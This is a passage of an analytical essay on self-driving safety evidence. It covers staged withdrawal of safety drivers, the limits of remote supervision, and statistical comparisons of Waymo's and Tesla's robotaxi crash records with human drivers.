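A sudden increase in growth shortens the horizon. In one example by Bishop and colleagues, a company runs five vehicles for two years without a mishap, which would give those five vehicles a horizon of ten years. It then starts adding ten vehicles a month, and the horizon drops to ten months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. The company can therefore choose a growth rate that leaves it enough time to react to early signs of trouble.

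Tesla's driverless taxis show how quickly a fleet can reach its horizon. Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* that they drove 380,000 miles without a monitor in the car between January 22 and July 22, 2026, and that the company claimed "zero notable incidents". If we accept this claim and a prior of 92%, the horizon in July was another 1.9 million miles. A fleet of constant size would have taken 30 months to drive that distance, and a fleet growing steadily from zero would have taken almost nine months. Tesla's fleet drove it in less than three months. The fleet had passed a million miles by September 3, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, and 3.1 million by October 18, according to the company's safety report, as cited in TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

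More clean miles in the meantime would have extended the horizon. But anyone who wanted to study the first six months before deciding on the next 1.9 million miles had very little time.

The word "notable" also matters here. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post critical of Tesla, says the company had reported driverless crashes to NHTSA since May. Most may have been too minor to worry about. But a company has to decide what counts as a mishap before the stage begins. Otherwise it can keep its horizon forever by calling each new crash minor.

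### Why the method fits a mine better than a city

Bishop and colleagues think their method could cover the whole working life of a heavy truck in a mine or a crane in a factory, where the surroundings are simple and the software rarely changes. For cars on open roads, they recommend it only for the early period.

Nobody can credibly claim a high probability that a self-driving car has no dangerous fault, because its software is complex and relies on machine learning. The developer can at most claim that mishaps are very rare. In one example, the developer is 80% confident that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometers, which is close to the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers, and wants 90% confidence that further tests will pass without a mishap. Under these assumptions, testing can continue for three times the distance already driven without one. Suppose one car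 drives 10,000 km in the first month, three cars each drive that distance in the second, and nine do in the third. If these 13 car-months pass without a mishap, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

This shortcut treats "very rare" as "never", which they accept for about the first million kilometers. A fleet of 100 cars driving 100 miles a day each would cover that distance in two months. After that, the developer needs new evidence from simulation and other checks to support an even lower accident rate.

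Like the earlier calculations, this one no longer applies once the software or the surroundings change, unless the developer can show that the change made nothing worse.

Finally, a single mishap destroys the confidence. Early on, this is reasonable, because if a system that should have one serious accident in 100 million kilometers has one in the first 100,000, something is very probably wrong. But a system that exactly meets this target still has a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometers and a 50% chance in its first 70 million. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet show what a developer should conclude when that happens. If any police-reported crash counts as a mishap, developers will face this problem almost at once, because 100 cars as safe as the average car would have about one such crash a month.

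### Koopman's objection

Koopman thinks withdrawing the safety driver in stages will not work as its supporters hope. In his view, "safety testing" without a driver is unsafe, and starting small does not provide the evidence that was missing before the driver left.

The rule of three strongly supports this objection. Ruling out a death rate ten times the human one takes 27.5 million miles without a death, and a system that bad would kill about three people over that distance. A trial small enough to be harmless even with a bad system is therefore too small to show that the system is good. Running only ten cars means fewer people encounter one, but a pedestrian who steps in front of one is in just as much danger as if there were 10,000.

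A gradual launch is much better than a sudden one. The developer would stop after the first death, so the trial would kill one person rather than three, unless several cars failed together. Minor crashes would often give a warning before that. But the developer could instead drive the same miles with safety drivers. It would learn about many of the same errors from their takeovers, and the drivers would prevent most of the harm. At the hypothetical $1.60 a mile used earlier, supervising 27.5 million miles would cost $44 million. Removing the drivers first saves the company this money by exposing other road users to the risk.

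Supervised miles are an imperfect substitute for driverless miles, because safety drivers miss errors and some problems occur only in empty cars. For instance, a passenger may leave a door open with nobody there to close it. But a company can look for most such problems on a closed course.

The disagreement is partly about the prior. Bishop and colleagues start from a developer who has 80% or 92% confidence from verification and testing. If Koopman is right that evidence is missing, the justified figure may be 50% or less, and then 1,000 clean drives justify hardly any more drives. A developer who could defend 92% would already have done much of what Koopman asks for. He also wants developers to keep measuring safety after launch, and Bishop and colleagues present their method as one way to do that, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

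They could also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and a figure like 95% allows more risk per mile when the fleet is smaller. Suppose the mishap is a death and the stage lasts a year. If human drivers covered the 3.65 million miles that 100 cars drive in that time, the chance of a death would be about 4%, so a limit of 5% for the stage is close to the human level. For ten cars, the human figure is 0.4%, so the same limit would allow these cars to be about 12 times as deadly per mile as human drivers. A regulator who uses the confidence horizon should therefore also limit the risk per mile.

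According to Bishop and colleagues, a public authority may care most about whether there will be any accident, while a company that pays compensation after each one may care more about how many there will be. Neither measure accounts for who bears the risk or whether they agreed to it. An employee who rides in a car without a safety driver has at least some choice, unlike a cyclist in the next lane.

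On balance, withdrawing the safety driver in stages is a good way to limit the damage if the decision to remove the driver was wrong. The stages provide little evidence to support that decision, and none for the first empty car, because no driverless stage has come before it.

### How Tesla, Nuro and Aurora did it

Tesla opened its Austin taxi service in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and began removing them on January 22, 2026. In a video of an early ride, a second Tesla follows the taxi, and BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* notes that nobody had officially confirmed why. The whole Austin fleet did not appear to be running without monitors until August, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

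By then, Tesla had also expanded to other cities. It began driverless service in Dallas in April. By November 17, Texas had registered 1,507 Teslas for driverless operation, though Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) reports that the cars mostly keep to slow roads in small zones and avoid highways. When Tesla announced its San Antonio service late in 2026, it did not say whether monitors would be in the cars, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*.

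Tesla's withdrawal of safety monitors is staged in the sense that it started with some of the cars in one city. But the mileage in Tesla's October safety report begins on January 22, the day the first monitors left, so it can't show what justified removing them.

Tesla has also made it harder to go back a stage. Its newest taxi, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals. It has carried the public in Austin since September and in Dallas since November 19, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). If these cars have trouble, Tesla can restrict or stop them, but it would need different cars to bring back safety drivers, as Templeton's plan requires.

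Nuro took smaller steps with the taxi it is developing with Uber and Lucid. Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025) reported that people were still driving the cars by hand in October 2025. Nuro began testing the driving system with a safety driver that December. From April 2026, Uber employees could ride along, still with a safety driver, according to Electrek. Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* reports that Nuro got its California permit for driverless tests in May but did not announce the first such tests until November 24, after almost a year of supervised testing.

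The empty cars drive in four cities south of San Francisco. Uber employees will be the next passengers, and the companies plan to admit the public in early 2027. Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026) reports that Nuro also relied on simulation and on closed-course tests in Las Vegas, where empty cars had to handle crossing pedestrians and drivers who ignored the right of way. In Houston, the companies still test with a person at the wheel.

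This order makes sense. Nuro tested its cars empty on a closed course before testing them empty on public roads, and it did not treat its record in California as sufficient for Texas. The public will ride in the cars only after the cars have run without a safety driver for some weeks, although pedestrians have been exposed to them since the first day.

Aurora launched driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, with an observer in the back of the cab on some trips, but had to go back a stage within three weeks. On May 16, its chief executive, Chris Urmson, announced that the observer would move to the driver's seat. He explained in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (2025) that the truck maker PACCAR had asked for this "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". He was confident that the trucks didn't need anyone there, and cited 2.7 million tests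 and more than 6,000 driverless miles. The tests may be good evidence, but 6,000 miles without a failure rule out only failure rates above one in 2,000 miles.

Even if a truck's software never makes a mistake, its brakes and steering have to work, and PACCAR, Aurora's partner, knew more about those parts than Aurora did. It also helped that PACCAR could insist on its request, because Aurora would not have made the change by itself.

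Accounts of the observer's job differ. Urmson wrote that this person "will not operate the vehicle", while Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the person could intervene if needed. Both may be true, since a person told not to drive may still hit the brake when the truck heads for a stopped car. If the observer could intervene, the trips were not driverless in the sense used here, and a clean record from them is weaker evidence of safety than one from driverless trips. Lockridge's *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (2026) reported that Aurora had counted nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026. An observer was probably in the cab for most of them.

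In July 2026, Aurora introduced new trucks with nobody in the front seats, though an employee sometimes rides in the back to help with breakdowns. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* reported that the older trucks kept their observers because PACCAR and Volvo had not fully approved running without them. In September, Heavy Duty Trucking carried an announcement by Aurora's competitor Kodiak that Kodiak's trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run without the observer taking control, and that it would remove the observer by the end of the year. This is the same argument as the one from 1,000 clean drives, though Kodiak presumably has other evidence too.

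### Watching from somewhere else

Between a safety driver and an empty car, companies often use someone who watches from another position. These people can be very useful once a car has stopped, but they can do much less in the seconds before a crash:

| Where the person is | What the person can do just before a crash | What prevents more |
|---|---|---|
| In a following car | Stop the vehicle by radio, if it has such a link | The vehicle hides much of the road ahead of it |
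| In the passenger seat | Press a stop button, if there is one | The pedals are out of reach and the wheel is hard to use |
| In a remote center, giving advice | Usually nothing | The car must first notice that it needs help |
| In a remote center, able to drive | Brake or steer, if already watching this car | Video and commands arrive with a delay |

Even a short connection delay can keep a remote operator from preventing a collision that a safety driver in the car would have prevented. Suppose a car is traveling at 35 mph when a pedestrian steps into the road 120 feet ahead, and the driving system does not react. Hard braking takes about 57 feet. A safety driver who brakes after one second stops the car in 109 feet, just short of the pedestrian. A remote operator who reacts as quickly, but over a connection that adds a total delay of half a second, needs 134 feet and hits the pedestrian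 at about 18 mph. An operator who is also watching three other cars may not notice the problem until the car hits the pedestrian.

Someone in a following car might not see the pedestrian at all. The person following is better placed to notice when the vehicle drifts out of its lane or runs a red light, and after a crash they can help the injured within seconds, which a remote operator cannot do.

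A monitor in the passenger seat has almost the same view of the road as a driver. A stop button may protect the pedestrian in this example as well as a brake pedal would, if it brakes the car just as hard. But the button doesn't help when the car has to swerve or get off a railroad crossing.

Remote driving can also cause crashes. Motorhead counts five crash reports in which a Tesla employee was driving the taxi remotely. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the employee took over. The post adds that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another driverless taxi company, describes a remote driver at the controls. Five crashes are too few to estimate a rate, but a company that relies on remote driving has to count such crashes as a risk of supervision.

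Moving a safety driver to the passenger seat mainly reduces protection. If a driver catches 90% of failures from behind the wheel and 50% from the passenger seat, the move makes crashes five times as frequent. The developer also learns little about the driving system that the same person could not have observed from the driver's seat. A following car at least lets the developer test an empty vehicle with help close by. In either case, the developer should report these miles separately, since somebody may have been able to stop the vehicle.

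## What do the records of vehicles driving without a safety driver show?

When nobody in or near the car can take over, a failure usually ends in a crash, which the company has to report in the United States. We can therefore learn things from driverless miles that we can't learn from supervised ones. Waymo has driven far more driverless miles than any other company.

Waymo's researchers published their first comparison with human drivers in 2023, when the fleet had covered 7.1 million miles. The company's newest comparison covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights this benchmark toward the districts where its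 own cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies a crash as an injury crash if anyone was hurt, including people outside the Waymo car.

| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
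| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An injury, with a pedestrian involved | 94 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| An injury, with a cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| An injury, with a motorcyclist involved | 44 | 8 | 82% | 64% to 92% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published figures, and the intervals are calculated from the counts, treating the human rate as exactly known. Even the least favorable end of each interval is well below the human rate, so chance can't explain the difference. Any remaining doubt about the injury results has to be about how Waymo made the comparison.

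Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo's driverless cars don't seem to be hit from behind more often than human-driven cars, despite a common complaint that driverless cars brake for no reason and get rear-ended. Teoh and colleagues, in their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, although the interval runs from 65% less to 3% more. The complaint came up after a chain collision in Denver in August 2026, when two drivers said that an empty Waymo car had stopped suddenly for nothing. Waymo said the car was yielding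 to a pedestrian, and police cited the rearmost driver for following too closely, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*.

### Has the fleet driven far enough to say anything about deaths?

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. At the national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 1.1 deaths over 96 million miles, with a 32% chance of none. Over 271.3 million miles, they would average 3.2 deaths, with a 4% chance of none. A record without deaths would therefore now be fairly good evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than average human drivers.

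Westword counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August 2026, none of them considered Waymo's fault. In one, a human driver hit an empty Waymo car from behind in stopped traffic. In another, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by a passenger car whose driver fled, according to the incident report cited in Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. In the third, in Dallas in August 2026, a car struck a man crossing the street and threw him against a Waymo car.

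Two of these deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles. A human-driven fleet with an average death rate would have two or fewer deaths over that distance about 37% of the time, so the death count shows very little about how safe the vehicles are.

The national rate isn't a good benchmark, though, because it includes freeways and rural roads and counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues give the figures for a better one. In four of Waymo's five areas, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles away from freeways. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in six fatal crashes instead of two, and an average driver would do that well only about 6% of the time. Including Dallas and the roughly 34 million miles that the fleet probably drove in July and August raises that chance to about 10%. Waymo's cars are probably less deadly than the average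 car, but one more death can still noticeably change the calculation.

Leaving out the three deaths because Waymo didn't cause them would be unfair unless the human figure also left out blameless drivers. If, say, half of the human drivers in fatal crashes were blameless, the expected number through June falls from six to three. An average fleet would then have had a 5% chance of causing no fatal crash, about the same as before.

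Fault can also be hard to assign. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes the Dallas victim as hitting the Waymo car, while FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* describes both vehicles as hitting him. Counting every crash on both sides of a comparison, regardless of fault, avoids this problem.

Waymo's fleet could drive enough miles for a firm answer within a few years. By Kalra and Paddock's method, three deaths raise the distance required to show parity with human drivers from 275 million miles to about 711 million. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was driving about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would reach 711 million in the second half of 2028, which would be enough if there were no more deaths.

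### An outside count

Waymo has an interest in its own results, so the IIHS study is important even though it covers fewer miles. Insurers fund the institute, and they lose money if they underestimate how often a car crashes.

Teoh and colleagues read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they did. They judged that 22% of 736 incidents, from all companies, were or might have been serious enough to report. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these incidents in 50 million miles of driving.

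Vehicles without a safety driver had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 68% fewer, with an interval of 60% to 75%. Crashes with nonfatal injuries were 81% less frequent. The study found no clear difference for crashes involving cyclists, because there were only three.

Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the researchers probably did not favor Waymo, since they counted every "maybe" as a crash. Federal records list police involvement for only 68% of the crashes that the researchers were sure were reportable.

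The mileage is weaker evidence because both studies rely on Waymo's own figures, and no federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage. However, the 68% reduction would disappear only if Waymo had driven less than a third of the miles it claims. A company could hardly hide such a large discrepancy from its auditors and insurers, let alone from the cities where it operates.

The two studies disagree most about human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Two choices explain much of this gap:

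- IIHS used the whole urbanized area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark toward the dense streets where its cars drive.
- Waymo assumed that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raised its benchmark by nearly half to allow for them. IIHS made no such adjustment and instead left out Waymo crashes that people would probably not have reported.

Waymo's choice of area is more reasonable for a city like San Francisco, but it also makes Waymo's cars look safer. They still appear safer than human drivers when we compare Waymo's newest injury rates with the lower IIHS benchmarks, but by a smaller margin. In the four areas that both studies cover, human drivers would have had about 373 injury crashes by those benchmarks, and Waymo's cars had about 175. This is a reduction of 53% instead of 82%. The comparison is harsh on Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that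 human drivers would often not have reported.

IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. He also warned that the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion. His researchers had to read hundreds of reports by hand, which will soon be impossible as fleets grow.

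### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes includes an adjustment for human crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction is 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes with airbag deployments, and the reduction in those is also 82%.

Raw federal crash counts make Waymo's cars look more dangerous than they are. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 797 crashes involving Waymo cars in six months. The fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it had roughly one crash every 126,000 miles, more than twice the police-reported rate for the average car. But many of these crashes were very minor. In 41% of the collisions with vehicles or objects that Waymo has reported, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

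**Easier driving.** Like IIHS, Waymo doesn't adjust for time of day. This may not favor Waymo, since crash rates are higher late at night and 41% of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. None of its five areas has much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, so it doesn't measure safety in snow or on freeways. According to Quartz, analysts point out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. This matters for applying the result to country roads, but the cars don't drive there.

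Some critics say that comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with an average fleet that includes old ones mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. If so, it could explain a reduction of about 12%, but not one of 82%.

Insurance data support this reply. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Liability claims also come closer to measuring fault, since a blameless driver's insurer usually doesn't have to pay. But the study isn't fully independent, because Waymo employees took part in it.

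Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes, 31 had nobody inside who could be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries.

Another difficulty is that taxis drive some miles without passengers. If half of a fleet's miles are empty, it drives two miles for every mile with a passenger. An 82% reduction per mile is then a 64% reduction per passenger mile, compared with people driving themselves. The gap between these two figures is smaller if the comparison is with ordinary taxis, which also drive some miles without passengers.

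The total combines many software versions, including old ones, and Waymo says that splitting the mileage by version would leave too little data for each. Comparing the total at two dates gives a partial check on the newer versions. According to the Tucson.com report, Waymo's cars in Phoenix had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles through December 2025. The newer total implies about 12 more such crashes over the next 23.5 million miles, or 0.51 per million. These figures don't suggest that the newer versions are worse in Phoenix, but 12 crashes are too few to rule out a moderate change.

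The most recent count of serious injuries may also be too low, because Waymo classifies injuries from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it has not received the report before publishing.

The crash comparison leaves out failures that don't cause a crash. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) notes that a Waymo car hit nobody when it passed a stopped school bus in Austin in January 2026. The comparison also omits the cars that blocked intersections during San Francisco's power cut, except any that were hit. If a stranded robotaxi delays a fire engine, someone could die without any crash. According to Infobae, Koopman says that safety dashboards like Waymo's can work as public relations that plays down unusual failures and traffic jams.

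Totals can also hide questionable driving in the crashes they include. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road between cars near a school in Santa Monica. The car had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, and the child's injuries were minor. In Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to Thubron, in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. This is good evidence that the car reacted quickly, but neither the total nor the model can show whether the car should already have been going slower than 17 mph.

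These omissions don't undermine the result on injuries, but they mean that Waymo's cars can be much safer than average overall and still have errors that the company should fix.

### Tesla's shorter record

Tesla's taxis have driven far less than Waymo's, and the company has published less about their crashes:

| Period | Miles | What is public about crashes |
|---|---|---|
| With monitors, June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | About 800,000, by Electrek's estimate | 14 federal crash reports, with the descriptions redacted until May 2026 |
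| Without monitors, from January 22, 2026 | 380,000 by July 22 and 3.1 million by October 18, according to Tesla | Tesla's claim in July of "zero notable incidents"; federal reports of driverless crashes since May |

Tesla's robotaxis with safety monitors crashed once every 57,000 miles. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* reports Electrek's conclusion that this is about four times the human rate, which Tesla puts at one minor crash every 229,000 miles. However, the federal reports and Tesla's figure may not count the same kinds of minor crash. With only fourteen crashes, the true rate could also plausibly be anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, a range that includes the rate Dagens gives for Waymo, one per 98,000. Tesla's monitored taxis probably crashed more often than Waymo's driverless ones, but there are too few crashes to be sure.

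The monitors presumably prevented some crashes, which makes the comparison worse for Tesla. Nobody knows how many they prevented, so this record cannot be used to calculate how often the driving system would have crashed without them.

The redactions made it hard to tell what had caused the crashes. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, mentions a report that disclosed little more than that the car was making a right turn. When the descriptions became public, they showed that a remote employee had been driving in two of the crashes. In one, the car drove up a curb into a metal fence, and in the other it hit a construction barricade, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Dividing all the reported crashes by the mileage would have counted both crashes against the driving system.

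A company can later revise even the basic facts in its crash report. Tesla first reported a crash in July 2025 as causing only property damage, but in December it changed the entry to an injury with hospitalization.

Tesla's claim about its first 380,000 miles without monitors, reported by Compton, is weak evidence even if true. If "notable" means that somebody was hurt, average human drivers in the IIHS areas would have had a 57% chance of driving that far without anyone being hurt.

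The 3.1 million miles could show more if Tesla published every crash and the mileage by city, and said when a remote employee was driving. Average drivers would have had about 13 police-reported crashes over that distance, including about five with injuries, so a much safer fleet would have noticeably fewer. Motorhead claims that robotaxi crashes have lately increased faster than the mileage. This may be an early warning, or it may reflect the move into new cities, and the numbers are still small. The mileage is too low to show anything about deaths, since only 0.04 would be expected with human drivers.

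### Why Waymo's record doesn't vouch for anyone else

Waymo's record shows that a driving system can operate without a safety driver and injure far fewer people than human drivers do. But this record doesn't show that another company's system can do the same, because that system uses different software and different people decide when it is ready.

Cruise and Waymo both ran driverless cars in San Francisco in 2023. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of the incidents Cruise reported to be serious enough for a police report, compared with 18% of Waymo's. They couldn't compare crash rates because they didn't have Cruise's mileage. Cruise stopped driverless operation that October, and the Tempe crash had earlier helped end Uber's program. People who judge driverless cars by the longest record are therefore judging them by a company that kept operating.

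Waymo's record may not carry over fully to its next city either, and early figures from a new city can mislead. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than human drivers', based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. By June 2026, it had driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

The driverless record also can't have justified removing the safety driver, because it didn't exist yet. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Over 2021 and 2022, its cars drove about 850,000 driverless miles and had one crash that IIHS considered reportable. Human drivers would have had three or four such crashes over the same distance, with a 13% chance of having one or none. Even two years after the launch, then, the record was only mildly encouraging. Clear evidence came in 2023, when Waymo's cars had 16 such crashes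 in 9.1 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 37.

Waymo had other evidence in 2020, and its later record suggests that it judged that evidence well. The developer in the example might also remove its safety driver after 1,000 drives without intervention and then have an excellent record. That record would show that the driving system had been good all along, but it would not show that the 1,000 drives had been enough evidence to know this.
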